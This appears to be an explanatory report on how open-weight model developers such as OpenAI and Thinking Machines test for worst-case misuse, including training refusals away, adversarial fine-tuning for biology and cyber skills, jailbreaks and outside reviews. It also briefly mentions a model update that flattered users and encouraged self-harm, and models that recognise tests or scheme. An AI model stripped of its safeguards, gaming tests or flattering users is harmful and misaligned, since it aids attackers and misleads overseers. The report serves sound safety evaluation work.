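# How developers of open-weight AI models test for worst-case misuse before release

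## Why open weights need a different kind of misuse test

A large language model is a file of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them little by little, and they hold what the model has learned. Most people use closed models, which they reach through a website or an app while the weights stay on the company's machines. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The best-known families are Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and, from China, DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi. People often call them "open source", which usually overstates how open they are, because most of the developers don't release the training data or the training code.

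Publishing a model's weights lets a hospital run it on its own computers and keep patient records in the building. It also lets researchers study the model's inner workings, which they cannot do through a website. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that open models trail the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. It also reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A developer that publishes the weights of an equally capable model cannot count on most of those safeguards.

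### What a developer gives up on release

A company that hosts its own model can use system-level safeguards, including filters on requests and replies, monitoring for abuse, and account closures. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned and reported accounts in 2026 after people had used its closed model Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons. It also used what it had found to strengthen its safeguards.

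The weights file does not include any of these safeguards. A filter, for example, is a separate program that runs on the company's server, so someone who runs the weights at home does not go through it. Developers can publish a filter alongside the model, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says this can be very valuable. However, users can switch the filter off. Joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA similarly warns businesses that they may have to supply the controls themselves if they run open weights, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

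The developer also can't easily see how people use the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that a published model may run on the user's own hardware, general-purpose cloud machines, or dedicated model-hosting services. By default the developer sees no usage in any of these places, though a hosting service knows which models its customers run and could agree to some monitoring. A licence can forbid misuse but is hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms prohibit.

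No one can recall open weights after release. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. If a similar fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, OpenAI could not have done the same. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, can delete a model's page. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a real barrier to casual wrongdoers, though a motivated one can still find a copy elsewhere. Releasing a corrected version does not remove the faulty one either, since each user decides whether to install it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that because release is irreversible,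 everything a developer does beforehand matters more.

Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, changes the weights themselves, so this common safeguard stays with the model when the file is shared. But anyone who has the weights can change them again, and Casper and colleagues expect practical defences only to make this onerous. People routinely remove the safeguards of published models. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* describes how the Financial Times tested stripped versions of Meta and Google models in May 2026. The maker of one removal tool told the Financial Times that the tool had produced more than 3,500 altered models with 13 million downloads. These are the toolmaker's own counts, and downloads don't measure misuse. But CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a common label for stripped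 versions, so the order of magnitude of the model count is believable.

An attacker needs little skill of his own. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sorts possible attackers into four tiers, from ordinary users to groups with a developer's own resources. Once a single capable team strips a model of its safeguards and posts the result, everyone in the lower tiers can download it.

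### Ability and willingness

Refusal training mainly affects what a language model is willing to do, and has less effect on what it can do. Refusals are useful, but a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out, just as a locksmith who won't open a door for a stranger still knows how to open it.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, for dangerous capabilities in biochemistry and hacking, both with their safeguards intact and with them removed. The difference, which the paper calls the safety gap, widened as the models grew, presumably because larger models have more knowledge for refusals to withhold. If that pattern continues, refusal training will hide more of a model's ability in each larger generation.

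A developer can also target the ability itself by leaving hazardous material out of the training data, since nobody can restore an ability the model never learned. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this filtering prevents hostile retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities somewhat. However, Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper.

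The developer of a closed model can reasonably test the whole product, including its filters and refusals, because that is what its users will use. Tse and colleagues argue that a test for an open release should instead measure the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights by training them further.

### Five kinds of check

Before release, a developer can (1) measure how often the model refuses harmful requests, (2) run dangerous-capability evaluations on the model as it will be released, (3) run the same evaluations on a version trained not to refuse, (4) adversarially fine-tune the model to increase its dangerous capabilities, and (5) let outsiders review or test it.

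The simplest misuse test is to count refusals. Testers send the model a set of harmful requests and record the share it declines. The result describes how the model behaves for people who download it and change nothing, which is a large group because many users have neither the skill nor any reason to remove safeguards. It does not show what the model could do if it complied. It also can't be relied on once someone alters the model, because even fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the OpenAI paper on gpt-oss, that developers had estimated the harms of recent open releases this way. They call it a key flaw that such tests study only the released version.

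A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do. In biology, the model may have to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. In hacking, it may have to solve capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which are contained hacking puzzles, or chain many steps into a full attack on a simulated network called a cyber range. A high score on the released model means an attacker will have at least that much capability to work with, but a low score is ambiguous because the model may either lack the knowledge or have declined to answer. The released gpt-oss, for example, scored zero on a set of long biology questions because it refused them. Refusals distort some tests more than others, because many evaluations replace dangerous tasks with harmless ones that a model will attempt. Weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to bring out a model's full ability through tools, prompting or training,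 also lowers scores. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability altogether. Tse and colleagues therefore treat ordinary testing as a lower bound on the worst case.

To distinguish inability from refusal, a developer can train a copy of the model to comply with every request, use it only for testing, and run the evaluations again. A wrong answer from this anti-refusal version points to a lack of skill or to weak elicitation. The test also covers a common threat, someone who downloads a copy from which another person has already removed the refusals. The developer must confirm that the extra training left the model's general abilities intact, because a copy that lost abilities will look safer than the original. The test does not cover an attacker who teaches the model something new.

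Adversarial fine-tuning is meant to cover that attacker. The developer gathers specialist material in the hazardous field, trains the model on it, often with tools such as a web browser, and measures how much the model's scores rise. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists worst-case misuse testing, including deliberate retraining, among its priorities for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues say that simulated attacks of this kind give a tighter upper bound on what someone could extract, but the bound holds only for attackers no better equipped than the tester. Wallace and colleagues concede that their own effort may not have reached the maximum, since their training sets were small and their tools simple. Casper and colleagues add that no standard procedure exists, and that researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning although other modifications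 can also weaken a model's safety. The result is therefore best read as an estimate that depends on the tester's budget and skill, and low scores after a weak attempt are little evidence that the model is safe.

In outside review, someone other than the developer runs any of the other four checks. An independent biosecurity group or government institute may know the hazard better than the developer does, and has less interest in a reassuring answer. But if a developer reports in the model card (the document published with a model) only that external experts tested it, readers can't tell which checks those experts ran. An outsider who received only the finished model, for a short time, can learn little more than the developer's own tests of that model would show. Tse and colleagues argue that auditors of open-weight systems need full access to the weights and internal states. Anyone can test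 a model after its weights are published, but the developer can no longer withdraw them if the results are bad. Staged release is one way to give outsiders time to test before then. In an account co-written by Z.AI, Tse and colleagues describe how the company gave GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through hosted access, and released downloadable weights only after safety evaluations were complete.

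### Yardsticks for the results

Scores from any of these checks need a baseline for comparison. Uplift is how much more capable of doing harm a person becomes by using the model than by using the other resources available to them. Few of the usual tests measure it directly. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evaluations are harmless proxies for steps at which an attacker would get stuck. A model's high score on a protocol quiz does not show that a novice using it would succeed in a laboratory.

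A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires extra safeguards or rules out release. For example, a model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Tse and colleagues want such thresholds set lower for open weights than for closed models, because restricted access and monitoring can reduce some of the risk from a closed model.

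Absolute risk is the danger a model poses, measured against a fixed threshold of this sort. Marginal risk is the danger a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues built a framework for assessing marginal risk. In 2024 they surveyed seven kinds of misuse and found that, in most cases, past studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. A fairly dangerous model adds little risk if several like it are already public, but a series of releases that each add little can raise the total a great deal.

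### Three approaches

Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that there is no common standard for which of the five checks a developer should run or which yardstick to apply, and developers take different approaches. One is to attack the model before publishing it, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss. Meta and Google mostly assess the model as built. Google told the Financial Times that its open models go through rigorous internal safety evaluations before launch. A person close to Meta said that the company assesses its models' capabilities and withholds any version it judges a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Moonshot publish much less about misuse, but outsiders cannot tell from that alone how much testing they do.

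## OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. According to heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, chief executive Sam Altman had announced them in March, then postponed the release indefinitely in July because he thought more safety tests were necessary. Both models handle only text and reason at length before they answer. The larger one runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, so an attacker would not need a data centre to use it.

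OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and trained the models to refuse harmful requests. In dangerous-capability evaluations, gpt-oss-120b as released scored below the High threshold in all three areas covered by the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI argues in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that such results are not enough for an open release, because determined attackers could retrain the model to get past its refusals or make it more harmful. The company says testing should therefore cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning.

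OpenAI tested for absolute risk by asking whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. It also assessed marginal risk, which was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. Wallace and colleagues, who ran the tests, gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because a developer can do little about an open model after releasing it.

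### The assumed attacker

The attacker in Wallace and colleagues' threat model has technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the means to collect specialist data in a hazardous field, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars. But he cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. An attacker who could do that would have little need for OpenAI's weights.

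The difference between these two attackers is smaller than it looks. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $4 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model, but the assumed attacker seems to lack expertise more than money.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. OpenAI used the same training system that it uses for its own reasoning models, and few attackers could match that system. But gpt-oss had already been through a great deal of reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks, so Wallace and colleagues expected gains in particular hazardous skills and no dramatic change in general ability.

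OpenAI attacked only the larger gpt-oss model, using a copy from shortly before the end of its training, and ran it at its highest reasoning setting throughout. OpenAI did not release the altered versions.

### Training away the refusals

The team first made an anti-refusal version of gpt-oss, using an extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%. The model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so the procedure had not damaged the abilities the team wanted to measure.

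Wallace and colleagues tested this version separately from the versions with specialist training. Readers can therefore see how much of a rise in scores comes from compliance alone and how much from new skill.

### The biology run

To increase the model's biological capabilities, the team trained it to use a web browser while reasoning. OpenAI had earlier found that browsing substantially raises scores on biology risk tests. The training data included public question sets in biology and chemistry, internal sets (one built with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific), the browsing data behind OpenAI's Deep Research product, and the anti-refusal data.

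In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The team therefore used o3, a closed OpenAI reasoning model, to insert errors into protocols from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to spot them. Wallace and colleagues point out that a novice probably could not have assembled some of these datasets, and they see this as a reason to treat the result as an upper bound on the help a novice could get.

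OpenAI then compared the fine-tuned model with o3 and with three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so a model that scored lower than o3 would presumably be below High too. The table combines results from Wallace and colleagues with human baselines from the paper and the model card.

| Test | Task | Human baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the other open models |
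|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Answer long questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% (experts) | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on things known mainly to people in the field | 80% (experts' most common answer); 63% (80th-percentile expert) | One point higher | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Explain how to fix a faulty version of a published protocol | 54% (see below) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
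| TroubleshootingBench | Do the same for unpublished protocols from experts' own laboratories | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Lower | Significantly higher |

The fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline on Gryphon Free Response, which the released model had refused to answer. On the tacit-knowledge test, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert but none reached the experts' consensus. No model reached the expert baseline on either of the two protocol tests, even though the team had trained gpt-oss specifically to find errors in protocols.

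The paper and the model card differ on some details. Wallace and colleagues describe the 54% on ProtocolQA as the score of an 80th-percentile expert, while OpenAI calls it a consensus baseline in the card and adds a median of 42%, from tests on 19 scientists with doctorates. The models scored below both figures. On tacit knowledge, o3 ranks first in the card, but fine-tuned gpt-oss is one point ahead in the paper. That small difference may be because the card's results are for the release version of gpt-oss and the paper's are for a slightly earlier one.

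Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the anti-refusal training and the browsing tool. An ordinary attacker could therefore probably get much of the same gain without the seven-figure budget or specialist data, by downloading a copy with its refusals removed and connecting it to a search engine.

The team tried to raise the scores by running several copies of the model on the same multiple-choice question and taking the most popular answer, but this made no difference. It also checked whether filtering the training data had held gpt-oss back in biology. OpenAI had roughly halved the material from several biology-related datasets, which it had not done for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After the same anti-refusal training, the two models did about equally well on biology tests. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the filtering brought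 no easy gain in safety, but that an attacker may also gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. However, they say elsewhere that restoring the filtered documents might raise the scores further. The comparison tested only a reduction in biology data, so it provides little evidence about the effect of removing hazardous material altogether.

### Was gpt-oss more dangerous than existing open models?

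Fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model in the biology comparison, but the comparison favored it. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the other models or given them the same browsing tool, and had used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) only where those models declined to answer. When they compared the released version of gpt-oss with the other models, all without browsing, another open model already scored at or near its level on most tests. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss added minimal marginal risk.

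This conclusion depended partly on timing, because gpt-oss would have looked like a larger step beyond existing open-weight models if OpenAI had finished testing a few weeks earlier. OpenAI says it began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main comparison, and that Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing. It added both models and found them competitive with even the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

As an external check, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four automated tests with OpenAI. They covered knowledge of human pathogens, molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting, and questions that only a few specialists can answer. On average, the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The tests did not include Qwen3 Thinking or Kimi K2, which came out after SecureBio had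 finished.

SecureBio's work also included long design tasks, agentic challenges, and manual attempts to elicit harmful help. According to OpenAI's summary, fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528 across this wider set, but was less reliable than o3 and gave shallower answers. OpenAI adds that the browsing set-up for the DeepSeek model introduced some uncertainty. A lead of 3 to 5 points over a model that nobody had fine-tuned is therefore weak evidence that gpt-oss was more dangerous.

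### The cyber run

For the cyber version, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 high-school, college and uncategorised capture-the-flag challenges in areas such as cryptography and web applications. The model worked in a contained computer terminal with standard security-testing tools and could also browse the web. Because people post solutions to these challenges online, the team blocked every site where it found them, along with any page that showed a challenge's answer. The team saw no cases of the model using the browser to cheat.

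Wallace and colleagues kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also used five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. They had no human baseline but expected a security professional to solve all five ranges and most of the challenges. They thought a poor score would strongly suggest that a model lacked necessary skills, but a good score would not prove that it had reached High.

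The specialist training raised the score on professional challenges slightly, but within the margin of error. OpenAI reports that the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on these challenges. On the ranges, every model scored 0% without hints. The two documents differ on the results with hints. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored zero "unless they were given hints", while OpenAI states in the model card that no model solved any scenario even with them.

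The methods that worked in biology did not work in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals did not improve its performance. Browsing helped little. According to an automated classifier, the fine-tuned model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something helpful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools, and abandoning promising approaches too early. Training on more hacking puzzles does not fix these weaknesses, and gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to work as an agent. But a later model that manages long tasks better could become much more dangerous in cybersecurity without any specialist training, so the lack of improvement on cyber tasks should not be taken as a general finding about adversarial fine-tuning.

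The team also trained the model on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, and had it choose the best of several possible moves at each step. None of these methods added more than four percentage points, and none would have raised gpt-oss to o3's level.

### What 367 attempts means

An attacker can also simply try again. The main cyber scores already allow for this, because they count a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how many attempts the model would need to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They fitted this formula to their results, where k is the number of attempts:

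pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α describes how much the attempts resemble one another. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is smaller, repeated attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so each new one adds less. To illustrate with invented numbers, if p is 10%, twelve independent attempts would succeed at least once about 72% of the time, compared with about 31% if α is 0.5.

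The fitted curve reaches 75% at 367 attempts. Wallace and colleagues call the estimate naive, and it assumes that the pattern in their data holds over a much longer series of attempts. Its implications for security depend on the target. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on his own computers can fail hundreds of times without anyone noticing. On a live system, that many failures would probably alert the defenders. As running models becomes cheaper, making 367 attempts will be less of an obstacle to the first attacker, but anyone attacking a live system will still have to avoid being noticed.

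### Why OpenAI left out self-improvement

OpenAI did not adversarially fine-tune gpt-oss for self-improvement, the third area of its framework. A model reaches High in this area if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. Wallace and colleagues judged that gpt-oss was not close to this level. They also thought further fine-tuning was unlikely to improve the relevant skills much, because the model's original training had already included many software-engineering and research tasks.

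OpenAI tested gpt-oss without adversarial fine-tuning and reports that o3 and o4-mini remained ahead overall, though sometimes by small margins. In a test of reproducing code changes by OpenAI's own engineers, the gpt-oss models scored only two percentage points below o4-mini. Skipping adversarial fine-tuning here seems reasonable for a model well below the threshold, but the decision relies on a prediction that OpenAI did not check.

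### How much the results can bear

Nobody fine-tuned the rival models, so the comparison understates what an attacker could do with them and makes gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues expect most differences in set-up to favour gpt-oss, so if a rival still matched it, they can be fairly confident that the rival was at least as capable. This strengthens the claim that the release added little marginal risk, though they warn that a series of small steps could eventually bring open models to a dangerous level.

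The tests may understate absolute risk, because methods the team did not try could have raised the scores. The cyber training data covered cryptography puzzles well but contained no real-world examples of previously unknown software flaws. The model had only a basic browser or terminal, whereas other researchers had obtained better results with systems that track progress and hand parts of a task to several sub-agents. Wallace and colleagues also name specialist software and combinations of several models as possible improvements. They add that some margins of error were several percentage points wide, and that test scores do not measure practical matters such as how easy a model is to fine-tune or how often it makes things up.

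OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after fine-tuning. Outsiders cannot check this conclusion against a fixed standard, because OpenAI has not published a rule for how many expert baselines a model would have to exceed, or by how much. The Preparedness Framework defines High in words, and the company has published some indicative figures, including the 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench. Wallace and colleagues describe the decision as "a holistic process" that also takes account of threat models and available safeguards.

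### METR's review

Before testing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to criticise its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from an earlier trial of the method on o4-mini. They could also question OpenAI's researchers in a one-hour meeting.

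OpenAI accepted only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, dealt with elicitation or additional tests, and could be carried out within 14 working days with data it could obtain. METR did not run its own tests on gpt-oss or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's public account. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential.

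METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four main biology tests at the time on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. The protocol troubleshooting it tested was therefore especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High, and an error in the test could have changed the verdict.

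An error in an earlier version of ProtocolQA had led it to overestimate the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. At METR's urging, OpenAI also added the protocols with deliberate mistakes to the biology training. METR had also asked for a clearer description of low-resource attackers, data that separated refusals from lack of ability, and graphs showing how scores change with more computing effort. METR considers all of these requests fulfilled. OpenAI clarified its assumptions about low-resource attackers but left estimates of their costs for later work.

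METR regards its sixth urgent request as only partly addressed. It had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, with a justification for them and for the use of ProtocolQA. OpenAI explained that ProtocolQA measured error detection, which its other tests missed. When METR asked about the criteria again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. Pre-registration means fixing a standard before seeing the results, so that nobody can change it afterwards to suit them. But OpenAI did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure, so outsiders cannot check that the standard stayed fixed, which defeats much of the purpose of pre-registration.

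METR's and OpenAI's counts of adopted recommendations do not quite match. According to METR, OpenAI indicated in the model card that it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR's own table adds up to eight: five of seven on elicitation, two of six on additional tests, one of three requests for information, and not the single suggestion for a safeguard. Counting the partly addressed request as adopted would give nine. The published card has no separate figure for METR. OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from all the reviewers together and says that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked urgent. These totals are hard to reconcile with METR's. If 17 of the 22 recommendations came from METR, the other reviewers made only five, yet subtracting METR's six urgent items from the 12 leaves six urgent ones for those reviewers. OpenAI may have merged or relabelled some recommendations.

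OpenAI gives its reasons for rejecting three urgent recommendations, without saying who made them:

- One was to apply best-of-N scaffolding, in which the model produces several answers and the best one counts, to all evaluations. OpenAI replied that it had tried scaffolding in part of its tests and expected little from repeating everything.
- Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it reflects real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because removing the test would have left a major gap.
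- The last was to estimate how far an open model could help someone whose requests a closed model had refused. OpenAI answered that closed models rarely refuse the harmless stand-in tasks in its tests, so the exercise would show little about real malicious ones.

The last reply is true of the tests OpenAI had, but the reviewer's question is still a good one. An attacker could use a strong closed model for the innocent-looking parts of a project and an open model with its refusals removed for the rest. Measuring the danger of that combination would require tasks that closed models refuse.

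Although limited, the review improved the study, and outsiders know about the undisclosed thresholds mainly from METR's public account. The review covered the study's method, and the published documents describe only one of the three reviewers, SecureBio, as having tested the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

### Has OpenAI repeated the test?

OpenAI released two more open-weight models in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. They are versions of gpt-oss that sort content according to a policy supplied by the user, for example to filter another model's replies. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) explains that the company trained them without additional biological or cybersecurity data, and that its earlier worst-case estimate therefore also applies to them. This argument is plausible because an attacker who wanted a dangerous model could just as well start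 from the original gpt-oss, but it would not work for a new model with stronger general abilities. OpenAI also tested how safely the two models behave as chatbots, although it does not intend them for that use.

OpenAI does not appear to have released such a model with open weights. Its help page listed only gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard in August 2026, and its research page did not describe any of the products announced there between July and early November 2026 as open-weight. There is therefore no sign of a second round of adversarial fine-tuning by OpenAI, though other American developers have since run worst-case tests on the newer open models Inkling and Beam.

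In the version of their paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Wallace and colleagues conclude that the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss "is limited". The open models they compared it with date from mid-2025. Mozilla estimates in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that open models now match the best closed ones after about four months, so a developer that repeated the comparison today would have to compare its model with much stronger open models.

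## Newer American developers that test for the worst case

Two American start-ups released their first open-weight models in 2026 and published accounts of misuse testing that goes beyond counting refusals. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released Inkling on 15 July and Inkling-Small on 30 July. Reflection AI followed with Beam in November. Thinking Machines built on the gpt-oss work. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) credits OpenAI with the framework for fine-tuning safety and cites the paper by Wallace and colleagues.

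### What Thinking Machines tested

When Thinking Machines launched Inkling, which accepts text, images and audio, it said the model was not the strongest available, open or closed, and promoted it as a base for customers to adapt. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling scored 29.7% on the text-only version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, while the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 scored 40.1%. On Terminal Bench 2.1, which tests work in a computer terminal, Inkling scored 63.8% and GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. These benchmarks do not measure the ability to do harm, but a model that trails existing open models by this much is less likely to surpass them in hazardous fields.

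The company tested both Inkling models with internal evaluations, outside testers and a fine-tuning study. The internal evaluations had three tracks:

- CBRN and offensive cybersecurity. The team tested what the models know and whether they can put that knowledge to use in realistic settings.
- General misuse. This track covered direct requests for harmful content, as well as the models' behaviour when they work with tools.
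- Harmful content across media. The team paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, using text, images and audio.

Thinking Machines says that both models' results were in line with those of other open-weight models in every track, but the only safety scores in the two model cards are for refusals. On the half of the FORTRESS test made up of dangerous requests written to get past a model's safeguards, Inkling scored 78.0%, the highest of the six open models in its card. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.0%. Inkling also did well on the harmless half, scoring 95.9%, so its safety score did not come from refusing everything. On a second test, StrongREJECT, all nine models in the card scored between 98.0% and 99.8%.

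Inkling-Small scored lower on the adversarial half of FORTRESS, at 71.6%. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.7, an open model, beat both Inklings with 86.3%. These differences matter mainly to people who run a model unmodified.

Thinking Machines says that both models sometimes comply when a user makes a harmful request indirectly or through role-play. It recommends adding a separate filter, such as Meta's Llama Guard. A filter helps a company running a chatbot, but an attacker who downloads the model can run it without one.

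### The fine-tuning study

Thinking Machines describes its fine-tuning study as an attempt to elicit worst-case capabilities. The company made what its model cards call "refusal-suppressed variants" and ran its CBRN and cyber evaluations on them, but it has published no scores for them. It also does not mention training on specialist biology or hacking material, which was the more ambitious half of the gpt-oss test by Wallace and colleagues.

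How much this omission matters depends on the field. In biology, most of the improvement in gpt-oss came from removing refusals and adding a web browser, so an anti-refusal version of Inkling with a browser might come fairly close to the worst case. Inkling can use a browser well enough to score 77.1% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. But it is unclear from the model cards whether the anti-refusal versions could browse during the hazardous tests. If they couldn't, the study could have missed much of what an ordinary attacker would get.

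In cybersecurity, removing refusals made no difference to gpt-oss because it had never refused the tasks. If Inkling also attempts such tasks without refusing, testing an anti-refusal version will reveal little more than testing the released model. Wallace and colleagues found that specialist training did not help gpt-oss much either. Thinking Machines would need to run the same experiment to know whether that result holds for Inkling, a newer and much larger model.

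The missing scores are a bigger problem than the missing training. Without them, readers cannot tell how much performance rose after the refusals were removed, or whether the altered copies kept their general abilities, which OpenAI checked. Security does not obviously require withholding the scores, since OpenAI published the equivalent ones for gpt-oss without releasing the altered models.

### Four outside testers

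Thinking Machines gave four organisations early access to Inkling. Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, looked for violations of the model spec, Thinking Machines' written rules for how the model should behave. Handshake AI tested how Inkling treats vulnerable users in conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, tried to elicit dangerous chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cybersecurity capabilities. Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI systems, tested Inkling for scheming, sabotage and the ability to recognise when it was being tested.

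This programme is broader than the outside work on gpt-oss, but only FAR.AI's part directly addresses how much a determined attacker could do with the weights. Handshake AI's work covers harm to people in ordinary use, and Apollo's covers what the model might do against its user's wishes. Thinking Machines compared Inkling with public frontier models on that last risk and found Inkling's risk materially lower.

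### "Important but not sufficient"

Thinking Machines based its decision mainly on marginal risk, meaning whether Inkling would add materially to the danger from existing open-weight models. It concluded that this was unlikely. The company calls a finding that a model does not advance the dangerous frontier "important but not sufficient", so it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its capacity for customisation or its accessibility could make existing harmful capabilities easier to use.

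This is a useful addition to OpenAI's approach, because two models with the same test scores may not be equally useful to a novice. Someone who cannot describe a technical problem in words may be able to photograph it, but gpt-oss accepts only text. The internal multimedia track tests whether the model responds properly to harmful images and sounds, but it does not measure how much more a person could achieve by using them.

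Inkling-Small is much easier to run than Inkling. The full version of Inkling needs about two terabytes of graphics memory, or 16 of Nvidia's H200 processors, while a compressed version of Inkling-Small needs only 180 gigabytes, which two H200s can supply. Yet the two models are about equally capable. Inkling-Small scored 40 to Inkling's 41 on a general index by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, and 89.5% to Inkling's 87.2% on the science questions in GPQA. By the company's own reasoning, Inkling-Small deserved at least as much scrutiny as Inkling, even though it added almost nothing to the highest scores.

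Customisation is harder to judge because Thinking Machines sells it through Tinker, a service that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model with their own data and training methods. OpenAI had assumed that an attacker would have their own good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, but a service like Tinker makes that less necessary. Thinking Machines acknowledges that hosted fine-tuning allows more serious misuse than ordinary hosted access, but argues that the risk is still lower than with open weights because the provider can monitor customers and cut them off.

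### Releasing in stages

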